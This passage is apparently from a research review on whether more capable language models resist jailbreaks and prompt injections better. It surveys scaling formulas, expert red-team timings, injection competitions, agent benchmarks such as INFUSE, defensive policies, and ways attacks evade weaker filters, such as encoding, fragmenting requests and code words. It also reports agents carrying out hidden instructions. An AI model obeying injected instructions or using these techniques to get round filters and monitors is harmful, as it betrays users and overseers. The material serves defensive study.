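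The experiment used four attacks in which a model writes the messages, much as a human red-teamer would. PAIR is an attack of this kind. The requests were the first 50 behaviours in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. An attacker had up to 25 attempts at each behaviour and the best one counted, so the attack success rate is the share of the 50 behaviours that the attacker elicited at least once. With only 50 behaviours, the result for a single pair is rough. If an attacker's true rate were 50%, its measured rate could easily fall between 36% and 64%. The trends are more reliable because they draw on hundreds of pairs.

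More capable models were better attackers. Attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. Targets with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, were less vulnerable. A straight line through the exam scores accounts for 83% of the variation in vulnerability ($R^2$ = 0.83), which is a strong relation for such different models. This figure excludes four early Llama models from Meta that did not fit.

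Judges that reward useful answers would make more capable targets look more vulnerable, so their bias can't explain why Panfilov and colleagues found these targets less vulnerable.

However, HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so success rates on it can't show whether the capable targets recognised the attacks, as the argument from understanding predicts, or simply refused more often.

### From a capability gap to a success rate

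Panfilov and colleagues turned these results into a formula that predicts an attacker's success from the capability gap, meaning the attacker's capability minus the target's. They measure both with MMLU-Pro, but subtract the scores only after converting them to logits. For a score $x$ between 0 and 1,

$$\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The conversion gives more weight to differences near the top of the scale. A model that improves from 50% to 54% has removed 8% of its errors, while one that improves from 95% to 99% has removed 80% of them. Both gain four percentage points, but the second gain is about ten times as large in logits. The formula is then

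$$\text{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k \times \text{gap} + b$$

$$\text{gap} = \text{logit}(\text{attacker's score}) - \text{logit}(\text{target's score})$$

The constant $b$ determines how often an attack succeeds when the attacker and target are equally capable, and $k$ determines how quickly the success rate changes as the capability gap between them grows.

The formula also predicts how often human attackers succeed. Panfilov and colleagues set the human's score at 0.898, with $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. The human's logit is 2.175, about 1.69 higher than the 0.490 logit of a target that scores 0.62. Multiplying that gap by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives a logit of 2.13, which is a success rate of about 89%. The same steps give much lower rates for two stronger targets.

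| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Target's logit | Gap | $k \times \text{gap} + b$ | Forecast ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.490 | 1.69 | 2.13 | 89% |
| 0.898 | 2.175 | 0 | −0.79 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 2.944 | −0.77 | −2.12 | 11% |

Because $b$ is negative, an attacker that scores the same as the target fails more than half the time. The human attacker's chance of success falls to 50% when the target scores about 0.85, which is still below the human's score.

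The formula never predicts a success rate of zero, so it doesn't support the idea of a model that nobody can jailbreak. A target would have to score almost 0.99 on the exam to bring the human's success rate down to 1%. Even a perfect model would fall short of that score if more than about 1% of the exam's official answers were wrong.

The forecast also depends heavily on the human's score. The score used, 0.898, matches a 2020 estimate of expert performance on MMLU, the older and easier exam that MMLU-Pro builds on. A single person would probably do worse across so many subjects, but might be much better at jailbreaking than their exam score would predict. Against a target at 0.95, a human would succeed only 3% of the time with a score of 0.80, but 31% of the time with a score of 0.95. Small errors matter most for the strongest targets, because a percentage point at 0.95 changes the logit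 about five times as much as one at 0.62.

The 11% forecast also depends on the number of attempts, which it assumes is about 25 per behaviour. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be roughly 0.5%, and an attacker who made 500 attempts per behaviour would break about 90% of the behaviours. The true figure would be lower because behaviours differ in difficulty, but an attacker who automated the attempts could still do far better than the forecast.

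In this model, robustness depends on how capable the target is relative to the attacker. An attacker as capable as its target succeeds 31% of the time whether both are weak or both are strong, so the model predicts no gain in robustness if attackers and targets improve together. A deployed system that stays the same while attackers improve becomes easier to break. If it scores 0.85 and the best freely available attacker improves from 0.80 to 0.90, the predicted success rate rises from 20% to 50%. Panfilov and colleagues warn that better open models will increase the risk to existing systems.

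### The excluded models and safety spending

The four early Llama models were more robust than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which is the most likely explanation. If so, a developer's work can make a fairly weak model much harder to jailbreak, and neglect could presumably leave a strong model less robust than its scores predict by just as much. The $R^2$ of 0.83 covers only the models that remained after the exclusion, so it overstates how well capability predicts robustness across all the models they tested.

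Safety training could also explain part of the trend among the remaining models. The more capable ones tend to be newer and to come from developers that spend more on safety, and those developers may have trained them against attacks like these four. Having 600 pairs doesn't solve this problem, because there are only 29 targets, and models from the same family tend to share a developer and a training method.

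The study's design partly answers this objection. The formula predicts how well different attackers will do against a single target, whose safety training is the same for every attacker. Differences in safety spending between targets therefore can't explain why stronger attackers do better.

That reply supports the claim about attackers more than the claim about targets. When the target stays the same, only the attacker's score changes, so $k$ measures how much an attacker gains by improving. The human forecast instead keeps the attacker fixed while the target improves, so it is correct only if a gain in the target's capability reduces success as much as an equal gain in the attacker's capability increases it. The evidence for that comes from comparing different targets, whose age and safety spending vary along with their capability. Separating these causes requires experiments that hold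 training fixed, for example by changing only how long a model reasons before it answers.

### One exam for two skills

The formula uses a single exam, MMLU-Pro, to measure both skill at attacking and skill at resisting attacks, though the exam tests neither directly. Panfilov and colleagues checked which parts of the exam best matched success at jailbreaking, and found a correlation with the social science sections. They interpret this as a sign that persuasion matters, and urge developers to measure and limit their models' persuasive and manipulative abilities. The correlation makes the exam a more reasonable stand-in, at least for attacks that work through conversation. It also suggests that a measure of persuasion might predict success better than a general score, since people with the same general score can differ greatly in how persuasive they are.

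Other skills may matter for other attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compared several attackers against one defender, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and concluded that skill at prompt injection probably correlates with skill in other areas of cybersecurity.

Developers can also train a model to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to write attacks through self-play, in which attacking and defending models train against each other. It had some success against every model it trained against and produced a wide variety of attacks. Training like this could make a model a much better attacker without changing its MMLU-Pro score. The formula would then underestimate how well the model attacks, just as it underestimates how well a model with unusually thorough safety training resists attacks.

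### Four attacks and the people they imitate

Panfilov and colleagues chose attacks that mimic human red-teamers, which is a reasonable way to study human attackers at a scale that would be too expensive with real people. But four fixed methods can't cover everything skilled people do, and human attackers outperformed the automated search in the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues.

Experts have also kept succeeding as models have improved. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute were still jailbreaking every system they tested when Davies gave the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). The forecast could still be right, because it concerns the share of behaviours that attackers can elicit in a few attempts, and even if that share were 11%, a patient expert would eventually find a jailbreak. But the testers' success counts against the stronger prediction that capable models will stop being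 jailbreakable, at least for the models that existed then. Panfilov and colleagues suggest only that human attackers may become ineffective against future models.

Better attack methods could also change the curve. *AMT-X* (2026) tested an automated attack that proceeds through a conversation in planned phases, using six recent models and seven categories of harm, for 42 combinations. In repeated runs, the attack succeeded on 41 or all 42 under a lenient standard, and on 28 to 33 under a strict standard that required complete, real and operational detail. Seven results per model are too few to show which model was most robust, but the experiment does show that an automated attack could still get at least partial help from almost any of them.

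The attacker in *AMT-X* may have been more capable than those in the earlier experiment, in which case the high success rate fits the formula. If the improvement came from the method instead, success has risen at the same capability gap, which in the formula means a higher $b$. Raising $b$ from −0.79 to 0.79, for instance, would increase success from 31% to 69% when attacker and target are equally capable. Panfilov and colleagues estimated $b$ from four attacks, and it could change as people invent new ones.

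Finally, the forecast assumes a human attacker working alone, but real attackers can use models as tools. *GPT-Red* reports that its attacking model responds well to a few examples or to general guidance on strategy, and acknowledges that people may think of scenarios and kinds of attack that the model would not. A person could supply a new idea and have the model work out hundreds of variations. Their combined capability would rise with each new model, so a forecast that fixes the attacker's capability at 0.898 would become less accurate over time.

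## The view that robustness comes from defensive work

The UK AI Security Institute attributes robustness mostly to the effort and resources that a developer puts into building, testing and deploying defences. Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, accepts that more capable models tend to be slightly more robust, but has not seen evidence that capability is the main reason robustness has improved.

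### How long the Institute's testers needed

The Institute's testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tried to break. These jailbreaks produced forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. But the work required varied greatly. An expert broke one leading system in 10 minutes using an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack to break a system released six months later.

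The later system may also have been more capable, so this comparison can't separate the effect of capability from that of defence. The Institute credits the layers of defence that several companies had added in the meantime, including new safety training, models that monitor conversations as they happen, and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

Davies gives two further comparisons.

| Comparison | Faster jailbreak | Slower jailbreak | Ratio |
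|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |

The comparison within one model is the most informative because the model's general capability is the same for both kinds of request, so it can't explain why one kind took 30 times as long to jailbreak. Davies explains the difference by saying that companies have invested in defending against a narrow set of biological requests. Some of those defences, such as a separate model that detects only biological misuse, have no effect on other requests.

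The 10-minute result is also evidence against the view that capability alone brings robustness. Outside the area its developer had defended most heavily, a recent model took no longer to jailbreak than the older system that was broken with a public attack.

The difference may also be partly due to how many harmless uses each category has. The Institute notes that a category with few such uses may be easier to defend, because the developer can block more requests without frustrating legitimate users. Biological weapons may be such a category, while hacking overlaps with ordinary security work. The same defensive effort could then produce more robustness for biology than for hacking.

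The comparison also does not show whether the more capable of two equally well-defended models would be more robust. It shows that defences can make a large difference when capability stays the same, but capability could still have a smaller effect of its own.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, provide related evidence. Users can remove refusal training and switch off any separate filter with little effort, and the model remains about as capable as before. Davies's team found these models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, partly because an attacker can change the model itself instead of relying on prompts.

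The main weakness in the Institute's case is that nobody publishes a measure of defensive effort, such as the hours or money a company spent on each model. The Institute works with several developers and knows more about their defences than outsiders do. But without a published measure, people may infer effort from robustness, which would make the claim that effort causes robustness impossible to disprove. The time to a jailbreak is also, in Davies's words, a "pretty rough metric", and each figure comes from one team attacking one system.

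### Newer tests of leading systems

The Institute's Trends Report, published in December 2025, covers models released up to October of that year. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports a more recent result: Davies's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT after about six hours, compared with 10 minutes for requests outside biology on the earlier model. OpenAI may have strengthened its defences against hacking requests, but the newer model was presumably also more capable, so either could explain the result.

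In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The time experts need to break a system is a less useful guide to its security once a program can do some of their work. A system that took seven hours to break by hand in 2025 might take much less human time now.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each model reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by a factor of more than 100. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the tests, and FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for either would cost at least $14,000.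 Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for far less.

All four were leading models in mid-2026, so a hundredfold difference seems too large to come from capability alone. FAR.AI also sets a minimum standard for safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that developers can meet it with publicly described defences that several companies already use. If that is correct, a developer that falls short could fix the problem without waiting for a more capable model. The standard covers only attacks that cheap automated methods can find, so a team like Davies's might still break a model that meets it.

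### The 2025 competition

Expert testing is too slow to cover many models. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has gathered broader evidence through public competitions with prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran with the Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models.

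The models acted as agents, meaning they could use tools to carry out tasks. The organisers built 44 simulated deployments, each with rules for the agent and a goal for the attacker. In one, a shopping assistant had information that its user was 14, and attackers tried to make it buy a gun. Some attackers wrote to the agent directly, while others hid instructions in material it would read.

Participants' attacks succeeded more than 62,000 times, including at least once against every model on every behaviour. Gray Swan puts the attack success rate for individual models between 1.47% and 6.49%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives average success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for hidden instructions. The 27.1% average is about four times the highest rate for any single model, so the averages by attack type and the rates for individual models probably use different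 denominators.

The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. They compared each model's attack success rate with its GPQA score. More capable models were somewhat more robust, with clear exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, without a matching gain in robustness.

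The UK AI Security Institute's best-known statistic is an $R^2$ of 0.097 between GPQA scores and robustness, which means GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. The Institute calculated it from this competition's data, so the statistic and the competition count as one piece of evidence.

### The 2026 competition paper

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a later Gray Swan competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks. It tested only indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in outside data. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep its final reply from revealing what had happened. In one scenario, a spoofed marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

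The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so people could not pick a target by reputation. Most models faced 130 to 160 attackers. The attackers knew more than they would in real life, because they could see the conversation leading up to the injection and the exact action they had to cause.

ASR per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The correlation between GPQA score and ASR was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack. The p-value was 0.3, meaning that if there were no relation, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 30% of the time.

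Within Anthropic's Claude family, the more capable models were more robust. The attack success rate was 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, the least capable, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5, and 0.5% for Opus 4.5, the most capable. Models from one company probably share much of their training, so comparing them is a better test of capability than comparing models from different companies. But three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and Anthropic may also have done more safety work on its flagship.

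Comparisons between companies suggest that training matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA, yet their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. However, this pair exaggerates the difference, because Kimi K2 can't process images and so wasn't tested on the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer from screenshots. Gemini's ASR was highest in those scenarios, at 16.2%, compared with 8.9% in scenarios that used other tools. Dziemian and colleagues say that Gemini would still have ranked last without the computer scenarios, but by a much smaller margin.

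Meta trained SecAlign-70B specifically to resist injections, but it was not among the contest's leaders. Nasr and colleagues had already broken a version of it with adaptive attacks. Dziemian and colleagues group it with the open-weight models, which were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families. The effect of defensive work evidently depends on its quality and on the model it is applied to, as well as on whether a developer did any.

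Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the other models in the contest. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. The researchers suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. If so, defensive work has blocked the simpler attacks but has not removed a weakness that the models share.

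### How much a correlation from 13 models can show

A correlation of −0.31 with a p-value of 0.3 is easy to misread as evidence that capability doesn't matter. A confidence interval gives a better idea of what the data allow. The usual method converts the correlation $r$ to a new scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

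Here $n$ is the number of models. For $r = -0.31$, $z$ is −0.32. With 13 models, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.316. The 95% interval for $z$ extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −0.94 to 0.30. Converted back to correlations, the interval is about −0.74 to 0.29.

The data are consistent with a strong relation between capability and ASR, but also with none. At one end of the range, capability would account for more than half of the variation in ASR, and at the other, more capable models would be somewhat easier to attack. A contest would need about 41 models for a correlation of −0.31 to be statistically significant, and that figure assumes the models are independent, which models from the same family are not.

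The Institute's $R^2$ of 0.097 has a similar problem. It corresponds to a correlation of about −0.31 between capability and ASR. If the Institute used all 19 models from the replay test, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.67 to 0.17. "Minimal correlation" is a fair description of the estimate, but the true relationship could be considerably stronger.

Both intervals exclude a relation as strong as the one Panfilov and colleagues found, whose $R^2$ of 0.83 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.91. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of models. Panfilov and colleagues tested models of widely varying capability, while the competitions mostly tested leading ones. A relation is harder to detect among models of similar capability, just as height predicts basketball success less well among professionals than among the general public.

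If capability varied a third as much among the contest models as among Panfilov's, and the relation were otherwise the same, the correlation would shrink from −0.91 to about −0.59, which is inside both intervals. The competitions are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a model becomes much more capable, but better evidence that a buyer choosing between leading models can't use a GPQA score to judge their security.

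### An older result with the opposite sign

Ren and colleagues studied a wider range of models in 2024. They compared 26 chat models' capability scores with their results on jailbreaks and on older adversarial tests, which are designed to make a model give a wrong answer. One of the older tests, ANLI, has models judge whether one statement follows from another, using examples that people wrote to fool earlier models. Another, AdvGLUE, adds typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences to ordinary language tasks.

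| Test | What the attacker does | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Uses examples that fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Alters or adds words in ordinary questions | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Alters words with a stronger search | 45.8% |
| GCG | Adds a string of characters found by gradient search | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Uses templates that people wrote | −31.4% |
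| TAP | Has another model write and refine the request | −42.8% |

Ren and colleagues scored models by failed attacks, so a higher number always means more safety. Their negative correlations with capability therefore mean that more capable models were slightly less robust to jailbreaks, which is the opposite of what Panfilov and colleagues found. Most jailbreak studies report successful attacks instead, and there a negative correlation would mean that more capable models are safer. A reader who missed this difference would think that the two studies agreed.

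A model that understands language better will cope better with typos, because they make the text harder to interpret but the task is still to answer correctly. AdvGLUE correlated with capability about as closely as the same tasks did without the alterations (65.5% against 61.7%), so the alterations hardly changed what the test measured. A jailbreak test instead measures whether the model refuses, which understanding alone doesn't ensure.

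The negative correlations are also uncertain. If all 26 models took each test, the interval for TAP would run from about −0.70 to −0.05, and the intervals for the other two jailbreak tests would include zero. The attacks came from a fixed set, whereas Panfilov's attackers could adjust to each target. Differences in safety training could also explain why the correlations are negative. Llama-2 7B Chat had a below-average capability score of −1.86, and Panfilov and colleagues found that early Llama models were unusually robust for their capability. A few such models would be enough to make a weak correlation negative.

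Ren and colleagues conclude from such results that researchers can leave a safety problem alone if it will shrink as models improve, and should concentrate on the problems that will remain. Judging by the models of 2024, jailbreaks were among the problems that needed separate work.

### Later rounds of the injection competition

Gray Swan has continued to run the injection competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

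Developers also report results on a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect prompt injections. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes July 2026 figures for an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
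| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models and also the most robust, so capability and robustness again go together within a family. Yet Sol was barely more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The differences between companies are larger. An attacker was ten times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5, and a single attempt on Sol worked more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Every Claude model in the table did better than every model from another company, which suggests that Anthropic's training or priorities matter more than the capability of any one model.

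Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. Low rates like these still depend on the attacks used. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, which succeeded against Opus 4.5 on the first attempt 4.7% of the time and within 100 attempts 63% of the time. In the competition, only 0.5% of attempts against the same model succeeded.

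### INFUSE and a wider range of models

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-5.4, so a narrow range of capability is less likely to explain a weak correlation in their results.

INFUSE gives an agent 40 realistic computing tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up a server, inside an isolated environment. It hides instructions where the agent is likely to look, including in file names, configuration files and the output of programs. The 56 attacks try to make the agent, for example, leak passwords or create an administrator account. Across 19 models and 26,220 attacks without added defences, the average attack success rate was 19.6%.

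The correlation between ASR and MMLU-Pro scores was −0.28. The plot shows 16 of the models, and for that number the 95% interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.25, so the result is as imprecise as the others. INFUSE and both competitions produced correlations of about −0.3. This agreement makes a weak advantage for capable models more plausible than any one study would, although many of the same model families appear in all three.

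Individual models again departed from the trend. GPT-5 had an ASR of 26.3%, while the much smaller GPT-5-Nano had an ASR of 8.4%. The researchers found that GPT-5 often treated the hidden instructions as a legitimate step in the user's task and carried them out alongside the real work. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. In the Llama and Gemma families, the larger model was more robust, but Qwen2.5 32B was less robust than Qwen2.5 14B.

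Some low attack success rates in INFUSE have little to do with resisting attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but many of its runs ended early because they reached a spending limit, and the researchers warn against treating the figure as robustness. Weak models may also look safer than they are because they try to follow an attacker's instructions but fail to carry them out. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed only 17.5% of its tasks even without an attack.

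The main judge was a small model, GPT-4o-mini, which tended to miss successful attacks that human labelers had identified. But the judge's errors probably don't explain the gap between the two models, because GPT-5 also did much worse than GPT-5-Nano (25.8% against 5.6%) on a separate check for concrete traces of an attack, such as altered files.

The software around the model mattered too. The researchers repeated attacks that had worked in their own simple setup in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, using the same models and tasks. Only 22.4% worked again. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, because successful attacks don't always work a second time. In the repeat tests by Dziemian and colleagues, many failed on the same model they had originally broken.

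### Adding a defence to the same model

Models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of defensive work. A more direct test is to add a defence to a model and change nothing else.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues did this with five models on a difficult subset of INFUSE, where attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time. Instructions warning the agent about injections reduced the success rate to 14.3%. Marking where each piece of outside text began and ended reduced it by 32.5 percentage points. Two separate classifiers, Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, only reduced it to about 44%. Paraphrasing the outside text made two of the models more vulnerable.

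These defences sometimes made the agents less useful. The warning lowered task completion by 16.9 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B but raised it by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, possibly because the attacks no longer diverted that model from its tasks.

Reflection tested a similar defence on 11 models. Its agent software includes a short policy telling the model to treat tool output as data and to take instructions only from the user. The results below come from one of its two test sets, with 949 attacks per model in each condition.

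| Model | ASR without the policy | ASR with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% |

The policy did not change any model's underlying capability, and it reduced completion of ordinary tasks on this test set by at most 5.2 percentage points. It still affected robustness enough to change the ranking. Inkling 1T was by far the most vulnerable of the 11 models without the policy, but with the policy it was more robust than Beam was without it. Researchers who compare models running in different software could therefore mistake the effect of a few sentences in the instructions for a difference between the models.

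This experiment also shows that defensive work can take few resources, at least against a known attack. Reflection used a single fixed attack and says that its results don't measure robustness to attackers who adapt to the model or the policy. The adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues suggest the results would be much worse against such attackers.

Davies has seen the same pattern in two years of expert testing. Each time developers improved their defences, the Institute's team responded with more sophisticated attacks. Davies expects this to continue wherever attackers are determined.

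## The view that capability makes jailbreaks easier or more useful

Some researchers argue that a model's capability can help attackers in two ways. The first is that a more capable model can be attacked in more ways, because it understands disguised requests that a weaker model would not. The second is that jailbreaking a more capable model is more useful, because its answers are better. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, models could become harder to jailbreak every year while each successful jailbreak became more dangerous.

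### Two causes of jailbreaks

The idea that capability opens new routes of attack goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two reasons why safety training fails.

One explanation that Wei and colleagues give for jailbreaks is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that puts these aims in conflict. For example, some attacks tell the model to begin its answer with words that a refusal would almost never follow in ordinary text. The model has learned to follow harmless-looking instructions and to continue text plausibly, and both make it less likely to refuse. When Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the opening with a neutral greeting, the number of harmful requests that GPT-4 answered fell from 7 of 32 to 2.

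The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from a huge and varied body of text, but its safety training is much narrower, so the model can have abilities that the safety training didn't cover. For example, GPT-4 could read requests written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, and it sometimes answered encoded requests that it refused in plain English.

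Wei and colleagues predicted that scale alone would fix neither problem. A larger model trained on the same mixture of objectives still has to trade them off. As for mismatched generalisation, scale could make it worse, since every new ability is one more thing for safety training to cover. They compared GPT-4 with the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same 32 requests:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
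|---|---|---|
| A popular role-play template | 97% | 75% |
| A second role-play template | 78% | 53% |
| Request and answer both in Base64 | 3% | 34% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted the encoded requests only because it couldn't understand them, and 91% of its responses were too confused to classify. GPT-4 understood the requests and answered a third of them. But GPT-4 was also better at resisting role-play, so in this comparison greater capability made some attacks more effective and others less effective. An attacker who could try every method jailbroke both models on every request.

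The same experiments showed that safety training could be narrow. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed. Other attacks still succeeded on all 32 requests.

### Later evidence on new routes of attack

Several later studies found attacks that work better on stronger models. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) reports this for an attack that teaches the model a made-up code, which weaker models fail to learn. In *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025), an attack that exploits reasoning had a success rate about 8 to 12 percentage points higher on the larger models within several families. Because these attacks were built around skills that stronger models have, they show that capability can create a weakness, but not that stronger models are more vulnerable overall.

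Broader comparisons have mixed results. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, with models that don't. The reasoning models resisted some classes of attack better and others worse. Appending a malicious instruction to a prompt, for instance, worked on 29.9% of attempts against reasoning models and 7.7% against the others. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that larger reasoning models were worse at recovering from a short irrelevant thought inserted into their reasoning. To exploit this weakness, an attacker needs a way to write into the model's reasoning, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide.

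In *JailBound* (2026), mid-sized models were often the most vulnerable in their family. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma each had a higher attack success rate than both the smaller and the larger versions tested. Wei's account could explain this pattern if small models fail to follow the attack and large ones recognize it, but differences in training could also produce it.

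Mismatched generalisation also predicts that models should be easier to jailbreak in rarer languages, because safety training contains little text in them. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models in 10 languages and collected 1.9 million responses. Contrary to the prediction, 22 of the 61 were more vulnerable in English than in the languages with the least training data. Developers may have extended their safety training to more languages since 2023, or refusal may carry over between languages better than Wei and colleagues expected. Either way, an ability that safety training covered thinly doesn't necessarily make a model easier to jailbreak.

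Combinations of attacks may be harder to train against. They were the most effective attacks in Wei's experiments, with a 94% success rate against GPT-4. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also examines compound attacks, on the hypothesis that a model's safety training may not cover combinations of techniques it can resist individually. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of abilities, so a developer can't train against each one.

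The evidence supports a limited version of the claim, which is that new abilities open new routes that developers have to defend against. It doesn't show that the total number of usable routes grows with capability, and the weak negative correlations that Ren and colleagues found in 2024 are too uncertain to settle whether it does.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

A filter runs on every conversation and so has to use little compute, which is why developers usually build it from a smaller model than the one it protects. Wei and colleagues warned that such a filter would miss anything it couldn't decode, and called for "safety-capability parity", in which safeguards are as sophisticated as the model. The UK AI Security Institute has the same concern about codes that a strong model can decode but its monitor can't.

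Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, formalized this concern as a theorem. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle. A model with enough computing time can solve the puzzle and carry out the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve it or distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

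The theorem proves that some models have this weakness, but Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof is contrived. No developer would deliberately build a chatbot that solves puzzles to find instructions. The theorem also assumes that the filter cannot access the model's internal workings.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a weaker filter can still do well if it has the right information. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attacks on an earlier system in which one filter checked the user's message and another checked only the answer. Some attackers split a request into harmless-looking fragments for the model to reassemble. Others had the model answer in code words that made no sense without the question. Both methods relied on the model's ability to follow something the filters couldn't.

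Anthropic's solution was a filter, built from Claude Haiku 3.5, that reads the question and the answer together. It protected Claude Opus 4, a much more capable model. Testers counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 to the new one. The second result alone is weak evidence of improvement, because the old rate would have produced only about four, but a later version that also read whole exchanges had a similar rate, with 5 in 569,000. The filter was still much less capable than the model it protected, so at least part of the original problem came from what text the earlier filters were given.

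Cunningham and colleagues then added a probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. A probe can use the model's understanding of a disguised request, and it falls outside the assumptions of Ball's theorem. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that made the resulting system answer all eight questions in as much detail as an undefended model would.

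The filter's own capability also affects robustness. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) compared filters built from models of five sizes with the same amount of training data, and the larger ones were consistently more robust. Capability can therefore help the defender, but the developer has to pay for a larger filter.

### The jailbreak tax

Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues noticed this in 2024 when they built StrongREJECT, and *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named the effect and introduced a way to measure it.

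Grading an answer about building a weapon takes an expert, and publishing the correct answers would be dangerous. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, and making models refuse them. In some tests, they trained or instructed the model to decline the whole subject. In others, they reworded sums so that they appeared to be about bombs or drug trafficking. They then jailbroke the model and checked whether its answers were still correct. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

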